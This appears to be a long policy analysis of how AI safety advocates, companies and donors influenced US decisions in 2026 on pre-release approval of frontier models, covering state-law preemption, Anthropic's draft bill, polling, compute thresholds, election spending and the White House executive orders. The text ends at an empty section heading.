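Safety groups disagreed more about whether federal law should override state law than about anything else in the congressional proposals. The June draft of the Great American AI Act would have barred state laws on the development of AI models for three years. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose such a ban. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026) also quotes Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, who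 liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control but objected to the ban on state laws. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) judged the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but still worse than nothing as written. Anton Leicht thought accepting the ban might be worthwhile because the draft would start building federal institutions at once.

The FRONTIER Act would leave the states more power. It would still stop them from adding their own duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, a restriction aimed at the laws of California, New York and Illinois. But state attorneys general could receive developers' reports and seek penalties. Fathom, a non-profit that has long promoted independent verification, welcomed the bill but also wanted the government to be able to make companies close gaps in their safeguards early, "rather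 than only once a catastrophe is imminent" (Fathom, 2026).

In its framework, Anthropic advised Congress to leave state law in place unless Congress enacted a federal regime at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures.

### The dispute over Anthropic's draft

When the October draft leaked, critics judged it by that standard. Alex Bores, the New York legislator behind the state's RAISE Act, said that the draft was weaker than Anthropic's own framework and in places weaker than existing state law, so by the company's standards it should not override any state's law. Mowshowitz collected Bores's reaction and others in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*.

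Charlie Bullock's response was among the mildest. He called the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other developers had offered. He also liked its provisions for auditors who work with a company continuously and can see its information. But the draft gave the government almost no power to write detailed rules and a much weaker power to shut down a model than the FRONTIER Act did. It also did not require auditors to have a government licence, and Bullock argued that without licences they would compete to offer developers the cheapest and least bothersome inspection.

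Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, thought the country would be safer without the bill. He objected most to the combination of two provisions. States would lose the power to suspend a dangerous model, so only the federal government could do it. But the federal government would have to show a judge in detail why no alternative would prevent the catastrophe, and the judge would have to weigh the harm to the developer. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, said the bill would make it even harder for a court to stop an AI that threatened everyone.

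Some of the press coverage focused on the thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion, which Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) called far too high. They may be too high, but they do not make Anthropic's draft weaker than the rival FRONTIER Act, which has the same thresholds. The two bills differ in who decides and how much they must prove.

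Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, replied a few days later in a statement reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He said the draft put the June framework into legislative language for a few congressional offices and left out some things the company wanted. According to Cimino, Anthropic would rewrite the part on state law to make clearer that states kept a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a laboratory's ability to shut a model down. He said the risk figures came from California law and agreed it was probably time to review them. He wanted courts to guard against abuse of the blocking power but accepted that the standard must not be "so high that the power never gets used". He also noted that the draft would let a court halt a company's internal use of a model, which even Mowshowitz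 considered a big improvement.

Bullock had already given the best defence of the draft, which was that a president who disliked a particular AI company could easily misuse a strong shutdown power. After June, that fear was clearly realistic. Mowshowitz took the danger seriously but thought the government must be able to take a model down first and argue afterwards. The FRONTIER Act shows that a law can combine speed with review, because its provisional orders expire and the Secretary has to justify them. It would also let the department that took down Fable act first.

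Cimino said that the draft bill would leave export controls intact. If he was right, it would not have protected Anthropic from a repeat of the Fable directive. That counts against the suspicion that the company wrote the bill to protect itself from the executive branch, unless it tried to do so and drafted the bill badly.

Six weeks later, in an essay of 30 November, the company's chief executive, Amodei, asked for more. He proposed risk assessments before developers train advanced models or use them internally, evaluators inside the companies with access similar to that of employees, and possibly a wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could be used to help build its successor. Under his proposals, the government could block models that independent testing showed to be unsafe. He now wanted federal law mainly to set minimum requirements, with states free to go further in most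 areas, and he opposed any weakening of companies' liability for harm.

Mowshowitz agreed about state law and liability. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he doubted that assessments would bind a company determined to evade them, and complained that Anthropic had written one safety framework to satisfy SB 53 while keeping a separate one for its real decisions. Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to outlaw superintelligent AI, wrote on social media that laws were better than blog posts, as quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

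### Safety groups on the approval practised since June

Within days of the Fable directive, Shakeel Hashim published *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* in Transformer. Its subtitle called the directive a licensing regime but "not the one anyone asked for", though Hashim wrote in the article that the result was, "amusingly", similar to what many safety advocates and Anthropic had long wanted, since private companies should not decide alone what risks society bears. He objected that officials had acted after the release, without formal tests, agreed thresholds or a law written for the purpose, and that their feud with Anthropic cast doubt on their motive.

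Many advocates wanted the government to be able to stop a release, and it now can. But they did not get the system they designed. Anderljung and colleagues, *Certified Safe* and the FRONTIER Act all call for standards or written findings that the June decisions lacked.

Advocates also wanted oversight of what happens before release. When Trump signed the June order, the policy analyst Dave Kasten called its 30-day review a "reasonable compromise" but asked what the government would learn about powerful models that companies were using internally. He noted that Anthropic had been using Mythos internally for about a month before the government knew of it. *Certified Safe* proposed involving the regulator before training began.

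In the autumn, more than two dozen advocates asked the White House for transparency about its voluntary framework, IAPP reported. Mowshowitz, who wanted a formal power to take models down, said the "terrible ad hoc" way officials had removed Fable had done lasting damage to relations with allies and to trust in American technology.

| Group or advocate | Request | Does US practice match it? |
|---|---|---|
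| Future of Life Institute (2023) | A pause of at least six months in training the most powerful systems | No |
| Anderljung and colleagues (2023) | Safety standards, with licences only for the highest-risk activities | Partly: approval without published standards |
| *Certified Safe* (2024) | Consent before training and before release, against written requirements | Partly: consent before some releases, no public requirements |
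| Americans for Responsible Innovation; Alliance for Secure AI | No federal override of state AI laws | Yes, so far |
| Fathom | Licensed independent verifiers | No: the September accord promises outside auditors, without licences |
| Nathan Calvin, Encode | A workable federal power to stop dangerous models, with state powers kept | Partly: officials can act fast, but through export controls |
| Shakeel Hashim, Transformer | Power to block releases under a statute, with formal tests and thresholds | Only the power to block |
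| Advocates who wrote to the White House | Openness about the voluntary framework | No |

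## How advocacy reaches regulators

Safety groups are small compared with the companies they want to regulate, and they cannot force officials to act. If they helped bring about government approval of AI models, their white papers and open letters must have somehow influenced decisions in Washington. *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), by the political scientist John Kingdon, gives the best-known account of how this kind of influence works. Kingdon thought policy came from three streams that run mostly separately. In the problem stream, people argue about which conditions need a government's attention. In the policy stream, specialists draft and criticise solutions, often years before anybody in power wants one. The politics stream consists of elections, the public mood and the balance between organised interests. Policy changes when the streams meet, in what Kingdon called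 a policy window. A crisis or a change of government can open a window, which may soon close again.

In this model, a small group can rarely open a policy window, but it can succeed once one opens. Officials in a hurry tend to adopt existing solutions, which may come from outsiders who drafted them when nobody was interested.

AI safety advocates can have access to officials without influencing policy, but arguments about their power often treat access as proof of influence. A group has access when officials listen to it, hire its people or invite it to testify. It influences wording when its phrases or numbers turn up in a rule. It influences an outcome only if the government does something it would not otherwise have done. Calendars and payrolls record access, and anyone can check for influence on wording by comparing a group's proposals with the rule. Influence on outcomes is much harder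 to establish, because nobody can observe what the government would have done without the group.

### Warnings and public opinion

Advocates who warn the public hope that voters will worry and that politicians will respond. Polls show that most Americans want somebody to check AI systems before release, and that they wanted this before Mythos existed. Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, report a 2025 Gallup survey in which far more people chose independent experts to do the checking than chose the government. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026) found that 65% of 1,330 adults surveyed in February and March 2026 thought the government had done too little to regulate AI.

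The most careful of the earlier surveys is *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation. Respondents read arguments for and against each proposal before they answered. Most found the case against regulation convincing, but 79% still wanted AI programs that make decisions about matters such as hiring and health care to pass a government test before use. This is only indirect evidence about frontier models. The same pollsters had found 81% in favour in 2024. Between the two surveys, Trump revoked Biden's order and the White House came out against regulation, but public opinion hardly moved, so it cannot explain why federal policy changed direction twice.

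In May 2026, when the White House was considering tests of AI models before release, organisations with a stake in the decision ran their own polls. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *National Tracking Poll* (2026) found strong support among Republicans, but its question presented the idea as a plan that President Trump was considering, which probably increased their support. *Americans Want the White House to Safety Test AI*, from the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, gives some reason to think that Trump's name was not the only reason for the support. Its poll also presented the policy as the White House's, yet 79% of Kamala Harris voters supported it.

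The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the wording of a survey from 10 and 11 June, when Fable was on sale and the government had not yet acted against it. Respondents chose between "voluntary review", in which companies could let the government test their models, and "required review", in which companies would have to submit their models before release. Neither option covered what would happen to a model that did badly. A voter could choose required review without wanting officials to have the power to block a release, so the result is weaker evidence of public support for an approval regime than it looks. Another question described an executive order as one that officials were "considering", although Trump had signed it eight days earlier.

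In *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute's report on its survey, support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78% depending on the question's wording. The lowest figure was for national-security testing, with the objections stated, and the highest was for mandatory safety standards when the alternative was no regulation. Voters under 35 were less supportive than older voters, and only half of them preferred required review to voluntary review.

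Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) comes closest to covering approval itself. Six days after the government removed Fable, the polling firm asked whether federal officials should have authority to block an AI system "found to pose a risk". Most people said yes, but the question only covered systems whose risk had already been established. When Verasight asked whether people trusted the government or Anthropic more to judge a model's safety, 56% said they did not know enough about the situation, 30% chose the government and 14% chose Anthropic.

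The Future of Life Institute also polled Republican voters about blocking models (Kahn, 2026, *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*).

| Poll | Sample | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 2025, from Vigers and Lall | US adults | Who should test AI systems before release | Independent experts 72%, government 48%, each company 37% |
| Program for Public Consultation, July–August 2025 | 1,202 adults | Whether decision-making AI should have to pass a government test before use | 79% in favour |
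| Institute for Family Studies, 7 May 2026 | 1,000 Americans | White House proposal to vet AI systems for safety | 82% in favour, 4% against |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation, 8–10 May 2026 | 750 Republican voters | A plan Trump was considering, to let the government test advanced AI for national-security risks before release | 77% in favour |
| Future of Life Institute, May 2026, from Kahn | Republican voters | Government power to block models that pose a national-security threat | 87% in favour |
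| AI Policy Institute, 10–11 June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | Required or voluntary government review before release | Required 65%, voluntary 22% |
| Verasight, 18–19 June 2026 | 1,690 adults | Federal authority to block an AI system found to pose a risk | 80% in favour |

Numbers like these had little effect in the short run. In the week Trump was due to sign his executive order, more than 60 of his supporters, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, published a letter asking him to test and approve powerful models before release. According to Kahn, Trump put off the signing after calls from David Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Defense One (2026) also attributes the postponement to industry complaints. The calls delayed the order and probably led to the cut in the government's early access from 90 days to 30, but they did not stop it. Public opinion may have helped persuade Trump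 to return to the order, although nothing on record shows this.

The polls also don't show how much of the public's worry comes from safety groups. In the Institute for Family Studies survey, 88% of voters wanted the government to evaluate AI's effects on national security, and 87% wanted it to evaluate the effects on children and families. In Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem*, Shakeel Hashim calls traditional safety concerns a "very junior partner" in the coalition against AI, in which environmental groups and unions have larger constituencies. Support for government review doesn't imply confidence in it, either. CBS News' *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* reports this doubt across age groups and levels of education.

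### How the compute threshold became law

Advocates can influence policy more directly by offering a solution that officials can copy. The clearest example in AI is the compute threshold of 10^26 operations. Anderljung and colleagues discuss it in an appendix to their 2023 white paper as one way to decide which models a regulator should cover. One advantage is that a company can tell before training whether it is covered. The paper also notes that a developer who can afford that much computation can afford to comply.

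They had no "definite recommendation", however, and they acknowledged that a compute threshold has weaknesses. As algorithms improve, the same amount of computation produces a more capable model, so a fixed threshold lets through increasingly dangerous models. They suggested lowering the threshold automatically as new models scored better on standard tests. Someone could also take an openly published model just below the threshold and train it further.

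Biden's order of 30 October 2023 set its general reporting threshold at 10^26 operations. The white paper first appeared in July, but the revised version that gives the same figure as an example is dated 7 November, so that version alone doesn't show whether the order took the figure from the paper or the paper took it from the order. Both may have drawn on discussions among the same small circle of specialists.

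On 19 April 2023, Matheny, the head of RAND, told a Senate armed services subcommittee that new cyber weapons and bioweapons kept him up at night (Matheny 2023, *Artificial Intelligence*). RAND had long ties to the Defense Department. In a written statement, he urged the government to use the Defense Production Act to make companies report large computing clusters, training runs and trained models. He also called for licensing, according to FCW's *AI/ML advancements outpacing federal policies, cyber experts warn* (2023). Six months later, Biden used the Act to require reports on training runs but did not require licensing.

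RAND had helped to write the order. In September 2024 Ted Cruz (2024), then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, sent Matheny a letter demanding details. The letter cites Politico's report that RAND staff gave the White House "substantial" written drafts, especially for section 4, which contained the reporting duties. A RAND spokesperson had described the work as initial recommendations for some provisions. Cruz was a hostile source, who in the same letter accused the Biden administration of planning to use AI rules for censorship and complained of "woke" safety standards. But RAND did not deny taking part, and even its spokesperson's milder account amounts to influence on the order's wording.

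Cruz also pointed out that the order contained all six recommendations in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023), a senior RAND official's testimony of 19 September. The match is weaker evidence of RAND's influence than it looks, because Alstott testified only six weeks before Biden signed and may have been recommending measures he already knew were in the draft. Biden's officials had also obtained voluntary safety commitments from seven AI companies that July, so they might have ordered some kind of reporting without RAND. The evidence that RAND influenced the order's text is much stronger than the evidence that it influenced the decision to regulate.

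In 2024, California's legislature used the same threshold of 10^26 operations in SB 1047, which covered models that exceeded it and cost more than $100 million to train. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill that September and cited the threshold as one of his reasons. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models might give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous.

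The compute threshold may not have been the deciding reason for Newsom's veto of SB 1047. A year later he signed SB 53, which defines a frontier model by the same 10^26 operations. If he had thought the threshold a fatal flaw, he should have objected again. SB 53 required much less of the companies, several of which had campaigned against SB 1047, so the burden of the earlier bill is a more likely explanation for the veto. New York's RAISE Act also used the threshold. The version the legislature passed required large developers to ensure that their models did not create an unreasonable risk of mass casualties, according to Popular Information's *The AI industry’s $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections*. The version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 was closer to California's law.

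The threshold was federal policy only briefly. RAND researchers had warned in April 2024 that a new president could overturn Biden's order, and advised Congress to consider a more permanent measure. Congress did not act, and Trump revoked the order within hours of taking office. The threshold still appeared in state laws and federal bills, but Trump's June order did not include it.

Scholars who have extended Kingdon's model observe that people who promote a policy instrument sometimes look for problems to apply it to. The compute threshold has followed this pattern. It began as a first filter for models that might be dangerous, and legislators have since attached it to incident reports, audits and bans on release. Its spread from one legislative text to another shows that specialists had something convenient to offer, but the laws might also have passed with a different definition.

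### Fellows, advisers and staff

People also carry ideas into government when they take jobs there. The Horizon Institute for Public Service places AI specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies. It received money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also paid for much AI safety research. In 2023 its fellows worked in the Defense, Homeland Security and State Departments, and for Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were helping to plan AI legislation. Another fellow, who had come straight from OpenAI, worked for Senator Richard Blumenthal while Blumenthal was proposing a licensing regime for AI.

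This is clear evidence of access. A senator's office may have nobody else who understands the subject, and the person who writes the briefing note decides which options the senator sees. But that access is weak evidence that the fellow was the source of Blumenthal's plan, because Blumenthal had already heard the idea from Sam Altman at the Senate hearing in May 2023. The plan also never became law, so there is no outcome to attribute to anyone.

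RAND also trained people. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023) records a $10.5 million gift in October 2023, part of which Matheny allocated to a technology policy training programme. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* (2024) records another $2.5 million for training and research. But RAND's access to Biden's White House came from older working relationships. VentureBeat's *The widening web of effective altruism in AI security*, summarising Politico's reporting, notes that Matheny and Alstott had worked together in the White House science office and on the National Security Council before they joined RAND. Officials who wanted help with a draft could have called these two former colleagues regardless of who funded RAND's research.

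Paul Christiano made the best-known move into a government testing body when he became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute in 2024. He had helped develop a standard method for training chatbots on human preferences. The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* treats his move as part of a takeover, although it was a public appointment. The article also reprints a post that attributes to him an estimate of a 50% chance of doom once AI systems reach human-level intelligence. The job gave a researcher with such fears a part in deciding how the government would test models, but the institute had no power to stop a release.

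An administration can also close this channel at any time. Trump's officials dismissed the new head of the institute, now called CAISI, days after the appointment. Opponents of regulation have used the same channel with more visible results. David Sacks came to the White House from venture capital. He could still reach the president by phone two months after he left, and his call in May had a larger documented effect than any fellowship has had.

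### Who supplies the tests

A regulator that approves models needs a way to tell which ones are fit for release. People who design the tests can therefore affect what the government treats as dangerous without lobbying for any particular law. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues wrote that nobody had a rigorous way to tell in advance whether a planned model would have dangerous abilities. They urged developers and safety researchers to invest heavily in better evaluations. Public institutes in the United States and Britain then took up this work.

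How officials use evaluation results is harder to trace. According to Kahn, GPT-5.5 was almost as capable as Mythos in tests by OpenAI and by Britain's AI Security Institute, but US officials scrutinised it much less. If evaluation results had determined how officials treated a model, officials should have treated these two alike.

The institutes also compete with better-equipped agencies. CNAS (2025), a national-security think tank, found that expertise in advanced AI was concentrated in a handful of companies while the government was "playing catch-up". Kahn adds that CAISI's staff may lack access to classified information or the intelligence services' cyber skills. In spring 2026, the Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies argued over who should lead the testing. The June order gave the NSA the deciding role. Because the benchmarks are classified, outsiders cannot tell whether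 the NSA uses methods that safety researchers developed.

Fable's removal showed that officials can refuse a model without agreed tests. But they will probably need such tests to treat companies consistently or defend a refusal in court. Safety researchers may gain more influence over a system based on tests than they had over the June decisions.

### The fight over state laws

Safety groups have been better at stopping federal legislation than at passing it. In May 2025 the House of Representatives approved a budget bill that would have banned state AI laws for ten years. Within a week, the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media was campaigning against the ban, as its *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025) shows. The Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin* (2025) found that 55% of voters opposed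 the ban and 18% supported it, with the rest unsure.

Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* reconstructs the final days. On a Sunday in late June, Senator Marsha Blackburn reached a compromise with Cruz, the ban's main defender in the Senate. The deal would have shortened the ban to five years and exempted laws that protect children or creators' likenesses. That night LawAI, a legal research group, produced an analysis showing that the exemptions might not work. Advocacy groups took it to Senate leaders on Monday, while Bannon and the conservative activist Mike Davis reportedly called Blackburn's office. She withdrew from the deal and Cruz gave up. The Senate then voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

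That margin is weak evidence of how senators felt about AI safety, since Cruz himself endorsed the amendment once he had lost. The timing gives safety groups a better argument that they affected the outcome, because Blackburn made a deal on Sunday and left it the day after LawAI's analysis appeared. Hashim credits Encode, Americans for Responsible Innovation and LawAI, but they share the credit with Bannon and Davis. Nobody outside Blackburn's office knows which of them changed her mind.

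Hashim thinks it was a victory for opponents of the technology industry more than for AI safety. He bets that a ban covering only laws on extreme risks, like SB 1047, would have passed. He had a reason to play the victory down, because he had publicly complained that Monday that the safety movement lost every major policy fight. But Blackburn's conduct supports his view. She had been willing to give up state laws on catastrophic risk for five years in return for protecting children and creators, and she changed her mind only when that protection looked doubtful. The groups won by finding a flaw in that deal, which did not address their own main concern.

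In December 2025, about five months after advocates' victory in the Senate, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify burdensome ones. The order also called for a "minimally burdensome" federal framework, which the White House released in March 2026, according to EY. The Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of AI* (2026) reports that three surveys between June and November 2025 had already found overwhelming opposition in both parties to overriding state law.

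An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and the California and New York laws survived. But the episode shows that a small movement is weakest when a president can act by executive order. A bill has to pass through committees and two chambers, and an opponent may need to win over only a few legislators to stop it. A president can sign or revoke an order after hearing from a few advisers. Safety groups lost Biden's order when a president signed its revocation, and the December order also required only a president's signature.

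### Election spending

The newest channel is money for congressional candidates. *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) describes early efforts by three groups. Leading the Future, a network, wanted federal rules to replace state ones. Two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, set up Public First to support candidates who favoured regulation. Meta had its own committee, partly to resist state laws.

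Both sides depended on money from the AI industry. Leading the Future had $125 million from donors including Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Public First Action, part of the rival network favoring stricter rules, had raised $80 million. Half of that came from Anthropic, a frontier developer, rather than from safety groups.

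The two sides opposed each other most directly in a Democratic primary in New York, where Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, was running for Congress. An early advertisement against him said that groups funded by the convicted fraudster Sam Bankman-Fried were backing him, which Popular Information found to be inaccurate. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat Bores and Public First spent $15 million to elect him. Bores lost in June, and his defeat mobilised safety advocates. Brockman backed out of a further $25 million donation to Leading the Future after protests from OpenAI's own employees.

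Public First spent more than $63 million on the November elections, and 10 of the 17 congressional candidates it backed won. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates had won when NDTV Profit published its count, with two races undecided. Leading the Future had the higher win rate, but it gave freely to candidates in safe seats and did worse in harder contests. Two committees linked to it spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina who lost, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Guardrails Alliance, a smaller committee that wanted stricter rules, spent more than $1 million against two candidates, and both lost.

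Neither large network focused its spending on contested general elections, where it could have tested its power over the wider electorate. HR NEWS (2026), in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*, cites an Intercept analysis which found that they spent $50.7 million on primaries and put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, also found that both had largely retreated from most general elections. The wider Democratic victory makes it even harder to attribute any result to AI money.

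Feelings about AI probably influenced some voters. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* cites an exit poll in which 56% called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their choice. Because the question combined two subjects, a voter could have given that answer out of anger about electricity bills, without caring whether the government approves frontier models. HR NEWS reports other polls in which AI ranked low among the issues that decided people's votes.

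Election spending does not reliably buy a politician's position either. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the incoming governor of Florida, who then supported state AI rules that its donors opposed. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and another of its main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails. Election money may matter more as a threat to legislators who are thinking of sponsoring a bill, but that effect is hard to detect because there is no record of the bills they decide not to write.

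Two of the winners Public First supported, Scott Wiener in California and Manny Rutinel in Colorado, have written AI laws. They take their seats in January 2027, so they had no role in Congress when the decisions of 2026 were made. After the election, Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 Senate votes to pass. Safety groups benefited in 2025 from how easily a few legislators can stop a measure, and their opponents would have the same advantage against a licensing bill.

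## What moved each US decision in 2026

Safety groups, companies and donors all had ways of reaching officials in 2026. The government's decisions had different triggers and different people behind them, so it helps to examine each one separately to see which of these groups mattered. Seven decisions bear on approval: the April request that Anthropic not widen access to Mythos, the draft executive order, its postponement, the signed order, the directive against Fable, the limits on GPT-5.6 and the August framework. Much of the reporting on these decisions relies on anonymous officials and company staff.

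### Two tests for a cause

Political scientists often use process tracing to explain a single event. They work out which steps each explanation would require, then look for those steps in documents and interviews.

A hoop test checks for evidence that must exist if an explanation is right. If safety advocacy was necessary for a decision, the officials who made it must have encountered the advocates' case beforehand, perhaps secondhand, and nothing else they were considering can have been enough to persuade them. Failing this test seriously weakens an explanation, but passing it proves little because officials hear many arguments that they ignore.

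A smoking-gun test is a search for evidence that would be hard to explain without advocacy, such as a clause copied from a group's proposal or a rule against a danger that hardly anyone outside the safety groups worried about. Either would be strong evidence that advocacy influenced the decision. Most persuasion leaves no written record, so failing to find such evidence only slightly weakens the case for advocacy's influence.

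Both tests follow from the rule that a finding supports one explanation over another only to the extent that it is more likely under that explanation. Officials would have become alarmed soon after Mythos appeared whether warnings or capabilities moved the government, so the timing gives little reason to favor either explanation.

### The April request

The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* attributes the news to an official who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg. Officials gave two reasons for the objection. They feared that letting too many people have the model would be a security risk, and that a shortage of computing power would keep the government from getting enough use of it. Anthropic denied the second, saying "Compute is not a constraint" in a statement carried in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

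Officials wanted Mythos for themselves. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026) reports that the administration was seeking wider access to the model when Dario Amodei visited the White House on 17 April. The request looks more like an attempt to ration a tool that the government valued and did not want widely shared than a response to fear alone. None of the press accounts mentions a safety group asking for it.

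Anthropic's description of its Mythos model reached senior officials. When the company previewed the model, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting with leading financial executives, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*. At that stage, they can have had little information beyond what the company told them. Anthropic's warnings therefore pass the hoop test for April, meaning they remain a possible but unproven cause. There is no record of a safety group's argument reaching Bessent.

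### The draft order

White House officials briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on their early plans around the end of April, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*. The options ranged from a formal government review of new models to letting officials see a model first without being able to block it. Axios reported that Mythos first caused panic and that GPT-5.5 had since matched it.

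On 6 May Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, said that companies should release new models "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug". Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) reported the remark, one of the plainest endorsements of pre-release approval by any named official. Hassett said he was worried about models that create vulnerabilities in computer systems. But his own office was divided. Semafor's *Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg derail Trump AI order* lists council officials among those open to the industry's objections.

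The draft was much milder than Hassett's remark because developers could decline to take part. In *AI Governance by Phone Call*, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) compare the scheme with a "kick the tires" period that Frazier and Dean Ball had proposed on the legal site Lawfare. Frazier is affiliated with the libertarian Cato Institute, and neither he nor Ball is an obvious person to pass on the views of campaigners who fear that AI will cause human extinction.

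Safety groups had for years asked for testing before release, so the draft gave them part of what they wanted. But the most visible demand that month for something stricter was the letter from Steve Bannon and other Trump supporters.

### How the signing of 21 May fell through

Earlier that week, several officials who had worked on the order, including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, briefed David Sacks, the former AI adviser, on its contents. Sacks told them he could accept it, though he wanted a shorter review period. This account comes from anonymous sources in a Washington Post report, reprinted as *Silicon override* (2026).

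Sacks began to raise objections on the night of Wednesday 20 May. A senior White House official quoted in *Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns* (Cai, Haslett and Wendler, 2026) said that Sacks phoned Trump the next morning "unbeknownst to anybody, his own staff included, and derailed it". The White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already on their way to Washington.

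According to officials who spoke to reporters, Sacks argued that companies were already cooperating, and that reviews would slow American developers in the race with China and could hold up small updates to existing models. He also argued that a voluntary system could become compulsory in practice, and that a later administration could abuse it. The officials who had drafted the order replied that it would not delay minor updates and would not bind a later president anyway.

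A later president could use the benchmarks and habits of cooperation the order had created without being bound by it, so that last reply misses the point. Sacks was also right that companies would soon need government approval. But officials got that power over Fable from existing export-control law, so cancelling the order would not have protected anyone. Frazier and Rozenshtein warned five days after the postponement that, without an orderly process, the White House would meet the next threat with whatever it could "cook up in short order".

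Reporters disagree about the part Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg played in the postponement. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* says both men spoke to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, but one of the Post's sources said the calls took place on Thursday afternoon. Trump had announced the postponement to reporters that morning, so afternoon calls could have reinforced his decision but not caused it. Musk wrote on X that he had spoken to Trump only after the decision and "didn't know what was in the order". The evidence for Sacks's role is much stronger. Four people also told Cai and colleagues that the White House delayed the signing partly because several chief executives invited at short notice could not come.

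Not all of the industry opposed the order. Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated they favoured voluntary vetting.

Trump told reporters that he postponed the order because he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to endanger America's lead over China. An anonymous source told Axios that Trump "just hates regulation" and that the order was "just something doomers wanted". This is the closest thing to direct evidence that safety advocates influenced the order, since someone close to the discussions credited them with the idea. But the source was explaining why the order was unnecessary, and opponents of regulation call many different people doomers. The postponement is also evidence against the advocates' influence. People who had campaigned for regulation were relieved that the White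 House was about to act, but an investor who had left his White House post two months earlier stopped the order with a phone call.

### What changed by 2 June

Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, worked with Bessent and Cairncross to revive the order, according to unnamed sources in WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. Executives at several of the largest AI companies helped by telling the administration that their models would only become more powerful and that it could not delay an order indefinitely. Wiles and Bessent attended a White House meeting on Monday 1 June, and Sacks joined by phone. Trump approved the order that night because he thought enough of the industry accepted a 30-day window.

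Apart from the cut from 90 days to 30 and the consulting role for the Secretary of Commerce, the version in the Federal Register is almost word for word the draft published in Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*. The cut was the only important change made during the twelve days of crisis. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), citing one source, credits Sacks with keeping the framework voluntary and limiting it to advanced models. It also reports that he and Hassett's deputy, Ryan Baasch, pushed for the clause against mandatory licensing. All of this was already in the draft that Sacks helped to stop. He may have won these points in earlier rounds, but they were not new concessions in June.

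The signed order was officially meant to strengthen cybersecurity, protect critical infrastructure and keep the United States ahead in AI, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order's benchmarks measure only cyber capabilities. Eight days later, Amodei asked for compulsory testing in four areas, which Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* lists as cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Loss of control has long been central to the safety groups' case. If those groups had shaped the order, one would expect it to address loss of control, but it does not. Its content is consistent with an effort to calm banks and intelligence agencies.

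### Amazon's report to the Treasury Secretary

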